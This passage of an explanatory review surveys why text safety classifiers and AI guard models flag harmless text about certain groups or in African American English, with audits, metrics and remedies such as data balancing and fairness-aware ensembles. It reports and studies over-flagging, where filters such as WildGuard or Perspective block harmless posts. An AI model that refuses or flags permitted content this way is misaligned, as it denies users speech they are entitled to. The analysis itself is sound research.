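# Reducing unequal false positives in text safety classifiers with fairness-aware ensembles

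## What a text safety classifier does and how its errors are counted by group

A text safety classifier is a model that scores text for harms such as hate, toxicity or violence. Social networks run these classifiers on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' requests and the chatbot's draft answers. If a score is too high, the company hides the text, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Classifiers miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text, and these errors are uneven across groups. Harmless text is often more likely to be flagged when it names certain groups, such as gay people or Muslims, or when its author writes in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. Researchers have tried to even out these errors by constraining how a single classifier is trained or by combining several classifiers into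 one.

### From message to action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what advice it would give to someone who is just coming out as gay. The question is harmless. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a system that rates hate from 0 to 1 gave this question a score of 0.50.

To turn that number into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, meaning the score at or above which the system flags a text. The system would pass the question at a threshold of 0.7 and flag it at 0.4, even though its score is the same.

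Whoever runs the system has considerable freedom to decide what happens to a flagged text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, lists deletion, age barriers, temporary holds, warning labels, and leaving a text up without recommending it to anyone. Some platforms send a human moderator only the texts that score close to the threshold, while a blog with little money may delete everything above it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, advises treating scores "as signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". OpenAI also keeps upgrading the model that produces the scores, so developers may need to retune their thresholds.

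### The classifiers in use

Much of the research on unequal errors concerns toxicity scoring services, especially Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, which belongs to Google's parent company. Perspective estimates how other people in a conversation are likely to perceive a comment. According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a toxic comment is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to drive someone out of the discussion, and the service gives separate scores for insults, threats, identity attacks and several other attributes. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* describes the service in the past tense.

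Commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are similar to use. The customer submits text and receives a list of scores for categories based on the provider's content policy. OpenAI's current model covers thirteen categories, including harassment and instructions for self-harm. Customers cannot inspect or retrain these models, which limits how they can correct the models' errors.

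A guard model is a language model that a developer has trained to judge whether requests to, or answers from, another language model are unsafe. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are examples. As Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain, most guard models first produce a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and name a category of harm only if the verdict is "unsafe". A score is still there for those who want one. Before it writes the verdict, the model computes a raw number for every word it could write next. Call the number for "unsafe" *u* and the number for "safe" *s*. The probability of harm is then

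p(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)).

Developers can also ask a general-purpose language model, instead of a specialised one, whether to flag a text. Whether a harmless sentence is flagged can depend on which model they choose. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark that compares six general-purpose models with four guard models, includes a sentence much like the question above, in which the writer says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B did not. All three are small models, well behind the best of 2026, so the example is a poor guide to what a leading model would do.

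### Two error rates and what accuracy hides

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag. Neither rate is much use without the other. On one set of legal-domain texts in *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guard models and moderation services, Llama Guard 2 had an FPR of 100% and ShieldGemma had an FPR of zero. A classifier that never flagged anything would also have an FPR of zero, so ShieldGemma's result doesn't show on its own that it can tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

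Overall accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier gets right, so it does not distinguish false positives from false negatives. In an invented example, one classifier with one threshold judges 1,000 texts that mention group A and 1,000 that mention group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts | 800 | 800 |
| False positives among them | 20 | 80 |
| Harmful texts | 200 | 200 |
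| False negatives among them | 80 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 2.5% | 10% |
| FNR | 40% | 10% |
| Share of all texts flagged | 14% | 26% |

The classifier makes 100 mistakes for each group, so accuracy alone would show no difference between them. But it is four times as likely to flag harmless text about group B, and it misses four times as much of the abuse aimed at group A, so it is not obvious which group is worse off.

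Real gaps can be much larger. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's moderation service 400 texts about Jewish people from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of subtle hate speech. Half were hateful and half were not. The service flagged 385, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. The researchers also read samples by hand and found some of ToxiGen's labels doubtful, but doubtful labels could hardly account for so many false positives.

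The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are mistakes, because the two have different denominators. In the invented case, the classifier flags 80 of the 800 harmless texts about group B, so the group's FPR is 10%. It flags 260 texts about group B in all, so 31% of those flags are mistakes. Both figures are correct, but news reports often give one where a reader would expect the other.

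### Ranking and calibration

FPR and FNR both depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. To judge the scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

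A classifier can rank texts well and still make poor decisions about which ones to flag. On ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues measured a respectable AUC of 82.9% for Perspective, but at the threshold they used, it missed 75.4% of the hateful texts while flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Most of the hateful texts scored higher than the harmless ones but still fell below the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

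A high AUC does not guarantee that a classifier treats groups equally. Suppose three harmless texts about group A score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two harmful ones score 0.6 and 0.7, while the matching texts about group B each score 0.2 higher. The AUC is 1 within each group because every harmful text scores above every harmless one. But if the classifier flags every text that scores 0.5 or higher, it flags none of the harmless texts about group A and one of the three about group B.

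A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it calls 100 texts unsafe with 90% confidence, about 90 of them should be unsafe. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average those gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Liu and colleagues did this for nine guard models on public datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for judging requests and 11.4% for judging answers, and anything above 10% is typically considered poor. Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, whether or not the verdicts were right. When scores cluster at the extremes like this, moving the threshold probably changes few decisions,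 so it is less useful for reducing unequal errors.

Poor calibration also means that the same score can have different meanings. In its documentation, *How to select thresholds*, the moderation company Unitary tells customers to set a separate threshold for each class of content, because a score of 0.7 in one class does not match a score of 0.7 in another. The same mismatch could occur between texts about different groups.

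### People in the text and people behind it

"Group" can refer to the people a text mentions or to the people who write it. Texts usually mention a group through identity terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black". A tester can isolate the effect of an identity term by changing only that term. Sturman and colleagues give the pair "my sister is gay" and "my sister is straight". If the hate score jumps between the two, the identity term caused it. Texts that differ only in the group they mention form a counterfactual set.

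A tester can't change a text's dialect by swapping one word, because dialect affects grammar, spelling and vocabulary at once, and a rewrite can alter the meaning. In AAE, "she be working late" means that she habitually works late, and changing "be" to "is" makes the sentence about tonight. A tester can translate whole sentences, or collect texts by people who write in the dialect and compare error rates, but then the texts being compared differ in more than one way. The direction of the error also varies between filters. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of the filters that screen requests to image generators, found that one text filter over-flagged harmless requests in AAE, whereas OpenAI's moderation service tended to miss harmful ones.

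The two meanings of "group" sometimes overlap. Whether a slur is abuse or a reclaimed in-group word depends largely on who uses it and to whom, and a classifier that receives only the text may have little evidence of either. In the tests in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of two slurs at high rates and assigned largely the same harm categories to reclaimed and derogatory uses.

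### What counts as equal

Several standards of fairness are in use. *Equal FPR* requires that harmless text have the same chance of being flagged whichever group it concerns. *Equalised odds* requires both the same FPR and the same FNR across groups. *Equal flag rates*, which *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) and many other works call demographic parity, requires that the classifier flag the same share of each group's texts, whether or not they are harmful. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that the score stay the same when only the group in the text changes.

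The invented classifier fails the first three criteria. The table can't show whether it meets the fourth, counterfactual fairness, because testing that requires matched texts. Equal flag rates are an awkward goal for moderation because some groups attract far more abuse than others, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would flag texts about them more often. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how often language models refuse requests, describes the same problem with raw refusal rates, since groups appear unequally often in the harmful and harmless parts of test sets. OpenAI acknowledges in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) that its moderation model may show counterfactual bias towards certain demographic attributes.

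An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one decision. It may average their scores, take a majority vote, or feed the scores into another model that learns how to weight them. Sturman and colleagues used the last method, with scores from three existing classifiers. The first version of their ensemble gave the question about coming out its score of 0.50. After they retrained it on data that gave more weight to the groups with larger errors, the same question scored 0.02. They chose this example to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

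### Moderation in 2026

Platforms increasingly make these decisions without human review. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls automated moderation a permanent feature of online platforms and says it can spare human moderators from reviewing horrific material for little pay. Its sequel, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (York and McSherry, 2026), calls for regular bias audits and for appeals decided by humans. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, though EFF's wording leaves unclear whether that is a share of the harmless posts or of the deletions. Meta has since automated much more of its moderation. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation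 rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, language models have taken over roughly half of human review requests, and Meta aims to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts a Guardian report of 25 November 2026 in which several Meta employees described "skeleton teams" and AI systems that struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. They said that the systems often take down posts that should stay up, and that users now find it harder to get such mistakes fixed. Meta denied political bias and said that users can appeal, and that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. Both figures are averages, so a classifier could match them and still wrongly flag harmless posts about one group four times as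 often as harmless posts about another.

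## Why naming a group can raise the harm score

Toxicity classifiers have rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless, an example from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019). The classifiers learned this difference from their training data, texts that people had labelled as harmful or harmless, rather than from a rule that a programmer wrote against the word "gay".

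### How a name becomes evidence of harm

During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. If a word appears mostly in harmful texts, raising the score of every text that contains it improves the match, regardless of why the word appears there. People who abuse gay people often use the word "gay", while few people abuse anyone for being straight. If the training data also has few harmless comments about gay people, the classifier learns to give higher harm scores to texts that contain the word "gay".

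Suppose a collection holds 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic and 9,000 are harmless. The counts below are invented.

| Comments that contain | Toxic | Harmless | Weight of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 30 (3%) | 20 (0.22%) | 2.6 |
| "straight" | 5 (0.5%) | 45 (0.5%) | 0 |

The weights come from one of the simplest text classifiers, naive Bayes, which uses this formula:

weight = ln(share of toxic comments with the word / share of harmless comments with the word).

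The classifier starts from the odds that any comment in the collection is toxic, which are 1 to 9, or −2.2 as a logarithm. It then adds the weight of each word. If "some", "people" and "are" are equally common in toxic and harmless comments, they add nothing. The total for "Some people are straight" stays at −2.2, a 10% probability of toxicity, while the total for "Some people are gay" is about 0.4, or 60%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags only the sentence about gay people.

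The 60% accurately describes the collection, since 30 of the 50 comments with the word "gay" were toxic. But the sentence is harmless, and it contains no other evidence the classifier can use.

Modern classifiers are neural networks, which can account for how words combine. A network could learn that "gay" is harmless after "I am a" and a bad sign after "shut up you". But it will learn this only if the training data contain enough harmless examples that treating every mention of "gay" as toxic would cause many errors. In the invented collection, that rule would misclassify only 20 comments in 10,000.

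The same arithmetic can also make the classifier miss harm. If a collection contains little abuse of some group, the group's name gets a weight near or below zero, and hateful text about that group scores too low.

Skewed counts like these can come from the mix of people who write online, the biases of the people who label the texts, and the method of choosing which texts to label, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). In HateXplain, a hate speech dataset of short posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled as hate. For words such as "Muslim" and "Islam" the share was 97%, so only about one in 33 of those sentences would give a classifier a harmless example to train on.

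### The first full account and its remedy

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gave the first full account of the problem. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective. Early versions of their toxicity classifier had given unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They had trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles.

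The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. For "homosexual" the shares were 0.8% and 0.2%, while "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. "Transgender" appeared in only 0.02% of comments, or roughly 25 of them, which is very few examples for learning how people ordinarily use the word.

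Their remedy was to add harmless text. They listed 51 identity terms, found those whose use was most skewed towards toxic comments, and added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained those terms. They assumed the passages were harmless instead of having them labelled, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length.

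In the invented collection, the same remedy would mean adding 250 harmless comments containing "gay". The word would then appear in 30 toxic and 270 harmless comments, its weight would fall from 2.6 to 0.03, and the score of "Some people are gay" would drop from 60% to 10%. A comment such as "gay people are disgusting" could still get a high score, but the score would have to come from the word "disgusting".

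To test the remedy, Dixon and colleagues trained three versions of the classifier ten times each: the original, the balanced version, and a control with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages. They tested them on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. They then added up the gaps between each term's FPR and the overall FPR. The total was 29% lower for the balanced version than for the original, and 5% higher for the control, so the improvement came from the choice of text rather than the extra volume. The gaps in FNR shrank by 16%. The AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments fell only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.959.

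This gain was useful and took little effort, but about 70% of the FPR gap remained. The template sentences are much simpler than real comments, and the method helps only with words that someone has thought to list.

Dixon and colleagues also pointed out that the harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes high-scoring comments, it puts people who write about being gay at a disadvantage. But if it holds every comment for review and starts with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" get published sooner than others.

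### Five commercial services in 2024

Seven years later, Hartmann and colleagues audited commercial moderation services to see whether they had fixed this well-known fault. They sent more than five million queries to the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and to Perspective, covering eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. They compared error rates and ran word-swap tests between 3 March and 15 April 2024, then repeated both from 15 June to 11 July with consistent results. A third experiment, which traced scores to individual words, ran from 12 July to 18 August.

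They used four datasets. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focus on implicit hate, such as stereotypes and insinuations without slurs. Civil Comments contains longer comments, and HateXplain contains short posts with explicit abuse. The table gives each service's FPR and then its FNR, as percentages for all groups combined.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
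|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 |
| Google | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 |
| Microsoft | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 / 33.2 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 |
| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 |

One of the audit's figures for OpenAI on ToxiGen looks like a mistake. The audit reports an FPR of 5.6%, an FNR of 33.2% and an accuracy of 70.3%. Because ToxiGen has equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, that FPR and accuracy imply an FNR of about 54%.

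Every service flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, and most missed a large share of the implicit hate in ToxiGen and SBIC. Classifiers that rely on particular words would be expected to make roughly these errors, because implicit hate often lacks those words and harmless posts in HateXplain often contain them. Perspective did much better on Civil Comments, which its developer, Jigsaw, published, than on the other datasets.

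The errors also differed by group. The most extreme case was Google's service, which flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. A different threshold would not have fixed this. The researchers measured an AUC for each group after mixing the group's texts with an equal number from the whole dataset. Google's AUC was 49% for Jewish people and 41% for disabled people, no better than random scores. OpenAI's was 86% for Jewish people and 93% for disabled people.

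Error rates may differ between groups because the texts about one group are harder to judge, so the word-swap tests change only the group named. The researchers paired 34 words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and compared scores for 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36.

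Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score most consistently, in every service and both sets of sentences. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher than its counterpart on average, but "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher, perhaps because abusers rarely use the acronym. Amazon's service had the largest increases, for words about Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's had the smallest overall. Words for Latinx people usually scored lower than the matching words for white people. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of abuse against Latinx and Asian people, which would also explain why the services often missed hate against them.

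The swaps changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. A hateful sentence already scores close to the maximum, so naming a group can raise its score only slightly. The effect of a name is therefore most visible in over-flagging.

Google's service had a high false positive rate for texts about Muslims, yet the word swaps showed that the words for the group did not raise the harm score much by themselves. The researchers suggest that other words in those texts may have been responsible, but they could not confirm this.

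The third experiment used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. SHAP hides different combinations of words in a text, sends each version to the service, and averages how much the score changes when a given word is visible. Among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen were "gay", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 were identity terms. When the services missed hate, the words that lowered the score were often pleasant ones such as "lucky", "brave" and "health".

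Two of the researchers then read 928 of the false positives. They attributed 27% of Microsoft's to a neutral mention of a group, compared with 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Another 35% of Google's described hateful subjects, such as political events, without endorsing them. The readers could see the SHAP results while they sorted the texts, so their reading doesn't independently confirm that the group names caused the errors. The word-swap tests are stronger evidence. All of this evidence dates from 2024, and at least one company, OpenAI, has since replaced the model that the researchers tested.

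### Films, television and chatbot filters

Chatbot companies use similar classifiers to screen what their models write, including stories. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues studied whose stories such filters would block in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024). They tested Perspective, OpenAI's and Google's moderation services, Llama Guard, and an Anthropic language model with the company's moderation prompt.

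The researchers used seven datasets. Four contained short online texts, including 445,293 comments from a Jigsaw collection. The other three contained longer texts: OpenAI's moderation dataset and two new sets of film plots and television episode summaries, which the researchers gathered from the 10,000 most popular titles on a film database. They used age ratings to label the summaries instead of paying people to do it. If a film was suitable for 13-year-olds, they counted its plot summary as harmless. That seems fair, since a summary is usually milder than the film.

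The researchers sorted texts into nine identity groups: women, men, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT, white, non-white and disabled people. Where a dataset lacked identity labels, they searched for words from Wikipedia's lists of slurs and group names. This method agreed with human labels 93% to 99.8% of the time. For films and television, they used categories and tags that volunteers had added on Wikipedia and IMDb.

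Proebsting and colleagues measure "speech suppression" by dividing a group's FPR by the FPR for the whole dataset. A value above 1 means that the filter flags harmless text about the group more often than harmless text in general. The invented classifier in the previous section flagged 100 of 1,600 harmless texts, or 6.25%, so its ratio would be 1.6 for group B and 0.4 for group A. The ratio allows comparisons between strict and lenient services, but it doesn't show how high the FPRs are. An FPR of 0.2% against an overall 0.1% gives a ratio of 2, and so does 40% against 20%. The measure also deliberately excludes missed harm, because they wanted to study censorship.

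Seven of the nine groups, all except straight people and Christians, had ratios above 1, with slight variation between services. Men and white people were among the seven, so the penalty isn't confined to marginalised groups. That fits the mechanism, because the comparison includes texts that mention no group, and abusive writers name majority groups too. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, "white" appeared in 0.9% of toxic comments and 0.7% of all comments.

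The filters tended to flag harmless texts about disability as self-harm, texts about LGBT people as sexual, and texts about non-Christians as hateful or violent. Naming a group can therefore raise scores other than hate, and a developer who corrects only the hate score would fix only part of the problem. The filters made fewer such mistakes on the longer, creative material than on short online texts, although they often flagged violence in television plots that people generally consider acceptable for teenagers.

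### Words whose meaning depends on who says them

A neutral sentence about gay people is harmless whoever writes it, so better training data can in principle correct its harm score. Other cases are harder because the text does contain offensive words. People who argue against hateful speech, a practice researchers call counter-speech, often quote it. Members of a group may also reclaim a slur used against them and say it among themselves with affection or pride.

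Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) covered both in *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test sentences. They interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate and wrote 29 tests, each for one kind of sentence. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" is the harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five people checked each sentence, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed with its label.

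The researchers tested four systems: Perspective, SiftNinja (a commercial product), and two research classifiers built on the language model BERT. The table shows the percentage of harmless sentences that each system judged correctly, so the FPR is 100 minus that figure.

| Harmless sentences | BERT classifier 1 | BERT classifier 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100 |
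| Positive statement about a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Profanity without hate | 99.0 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |

All four systems did badly on the 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs. Perspective also wrongly flagged most counter-speech, and it accepted only 3.8% of sentences that reject hate by negating it, such as "No [group] deserves to die". SiftNinja's perfect scores on mentions of groups mean little, because it flagged almost nothing. It caught at most 10% of the plainly insulting sentences about groups, but 50% of the hateful sentences that contained slurs. It seems to have reacted mainly to the slurs, which would explain why it had the worst result on reclaimed ones. The systems handled ordinary swearing well, probably because harmless swearing is common in text collected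 online.

Real posts showed the same pattern. Dias Oliva and colleagues studied drag queens' tweets in 2021 and found that Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQIA+ speech and counter-speech, according to Hartmann and colleagues. These results come from systems from about 2020, and language models have since replaced many of them.

The 2026 audit *Policy Over Purpose* tested whether newer systems do better. It used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word (a slur against women). Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The audit compared their majority judgment with the outputs of four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective.

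The audit used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Over all three slurs, scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. On the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

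The definitions helped some systems but made Llama 3 and another general-purpose model less accurate. ShieldGemma improved the most, after its prompt was given a statement that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. The statement lowered its estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it stopped flagging some harmless posts but risked missing more abuse.

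The test was somewhat unfair to WildGuard, a model designed to judge requests to chatbots rather than standalone posts. The general-purpose models were also much weaker than the best models of 2026. But moderation companies often prefer small, cheap models, and the old problem clearly persists in those despite the newer technology.

### Whether the text alone can settle such cases

Suppose 100 people post the same sentence containing a slur. Seventy are greeting friends who share their identity, and thirty are abusing strangers. A classifier that receives only the text must give all 100 posts the same score, so it will either flag the 70 harmless posts or miss the 30 harmful ones, however much training data or computing power it uses.

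How often real posts are this ambiguous is a separate question, but at least some of the errors are avoidable because the text contains enough clues for a person. Röttger and colleagues kept only sentences on which nearly all their checkers agreed, and the checkers also saw only the text. The systems still got most of the reclaimed slurs wrong.

The posts in *Policy Over Purpose* were much less clear. They came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, an earlier project by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026). The researchers recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and each person judged 100 posts containing a slur against a community they belonged to. The table shows how closely they agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and researchers usually consider 0.8 high.

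| Question | b-word | f-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Should a moderation system report it if the author belongs to the group? | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Should it report it if the author does not? | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

None of these figures is close to 0.8. The lowest, −0.06, may be misleading, because when almost everyone gives the same answer, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement and alpha can fall to around zero. The rest show real differences of opinion. Two people gave opposite labels to a tweet about women who "want a lemonade moment", because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other saw nonsense. Some posts used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette. In interviews, a trans participant said they did not reclaim the f-word, which they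 associated with gay men who are not trans.

The annotators' answers also depended on who they assumed the author was. Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would report a post with Perspective's identity attack score. For posts with the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed the author was not Black and 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. No post with the n-word scored below 0.40. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if their authors were not Black. For the b-word, which is now common in mainstream speech, the scores were slightly closer to the annotators' answers when they assumed the author belonged to the group the word targets.

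The study had six to nine annotators per slur, all from AI networks, so it can't show what Black, gay or female users in general think. But it does show that people who share an identity can read the same post differently. Hiring annotators from the affected group therefore doesn't guarantee a correct set of labels, though developers sometimes assume it does. These annotators may still be the best judges available, but their majority vote can hide a nearly even split.

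Disagreement among annotators affects the error rates. Suppose three of six annotators would report a post. Flagging it is a false positive if the developer counts a post as harmful only when a majority would report it, but correct if half is enough. An FPR for reclaimed slurs therefore depends partly on how the developer combines opinions, and publishing the split along with the rate would be more honest. The disagreement also makes the kappa values in *Policy Over Purpose* look less damning, since no system could agree closely with every member of a group when the members disagree with each other. But WildGuard flagged every post that the majority considered reclaimed, which disagreement doesn't explain.

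Hartmann and colleagues suggest giving the classifier more context about the sender, the recipient and the topic of the discussion, which earlier research found to improve moderation. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting an author's identity for this purpose because it would support surveillance. Knowing the author's identity also wouldn't settle every case, since people use slurs to demean members of their own group too. The relationship between writer and reader probably matters more, and a platform may already know whether two users follow each other without guessing anyone's race or sexuality.

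*Policy Over Purpose* recommends sending cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers, although a reviewer who sees only the text faces the same ambiguity as the classifier. Another option is to let users choose what they see. Chance and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a participant objected to a setting that would hide the n-word, because Black users who wanted to avoid racist abuse would also stop seeing posts from friends who had reclaimed the word.

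## Why dialect can raise the harm score

A text can get a misleading harm score without naming any group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic. The two sentences mean the same thing in African American English (AAE), because "his ass" can stand for "him", and AAE speakers do not hear it as an insult. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, while an AAE greeting that used the n-word with an -a ending scored 90%.

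Dixon and colleagues tested a remedy that relied on a list of identity terms. Nobody can write such a list for a dialect, because dialects differ in grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary. Bias also enters the data earlier, when researchers decide which texts to collect.

### How AAE enters the training data

Twitter does not record its users' dialect, so most of this research relies on a detector that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) describe it in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Blodgett's team matched tweets to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from, and trained a model on the words associated with each area's racial make-up. For any tweet, the model estimates how much of the language is typical of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian users. Researchers treat a tweet as African American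 English (AAE) if the share typical of Black users passes a cut-off, often 80%. This is a rough proxy, because many Black Americans do not tweet in AAE and some people who do are not Black.

By one estimate, only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse, so researchers who labelled random tweets would pay mostly for harmless ones. Instead, they search for tweets containing offensive words. The Davidson dataset, a widely used collection from 2017 named here after its first author, started from about 1,000 terms in Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech. Annotators labelled 83% of the dataset's 24,783 tweets as hateful or offensive.

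A keyword search like this collects too many AAE tweets, and the ones it collects are unrepresentative of the dialect. In a large set of ordinary tweets, Davidson and colleagues found the n-word with an -a ending in about 2.25% of tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE and 0.15% of tweets by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. For "bitch", the shares were 1.7% and 0.5%. Every AAE tweet the search collects contains a word that an outsider might find offensive, and the search leaves out the AAE tweets about dinner or work that would teach a classifier what the dialect usually looks like.

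In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) found that annotators had labelled AAE tweets toxic far more often than Standard American English tweets. Using a looser cut-off of 60% for AAE, they found rates of 98% for AAE and 80% for Standard American English in the Davidson dataset. The rates were 84% and 26% in the Founta dataset, a 2018 collection that mixes random tweets with keyword matches. This leaves roughly 100 AAE tweets labelled non-toxic in the Davidson dataset and 200 in the Founta dataset.

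The naive Bayes formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this signal's strength. AAE tweets make up about 23% of the toxic tweets in the Davidson dataset but only 2.3% of the harmless ones. If a classifier could recognise AAE, it would give the dialect a weight of ln(23/2.3), or about 2.3. In the Founta dataset the weight would be about 2.6, the same as for "gay" in the invented collection. Real classifiers can spread the same weight over many words and spellings, even though they have no single input for dialect.

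None of this proves that the labels are wrong. Even perfect annotators would find a lot of offensive AAE in a collection built by searching for offensive words. Researchers have directly tested the separate question of whether annotators also misjudge harmless AAE.

### What annotators know about the dialect

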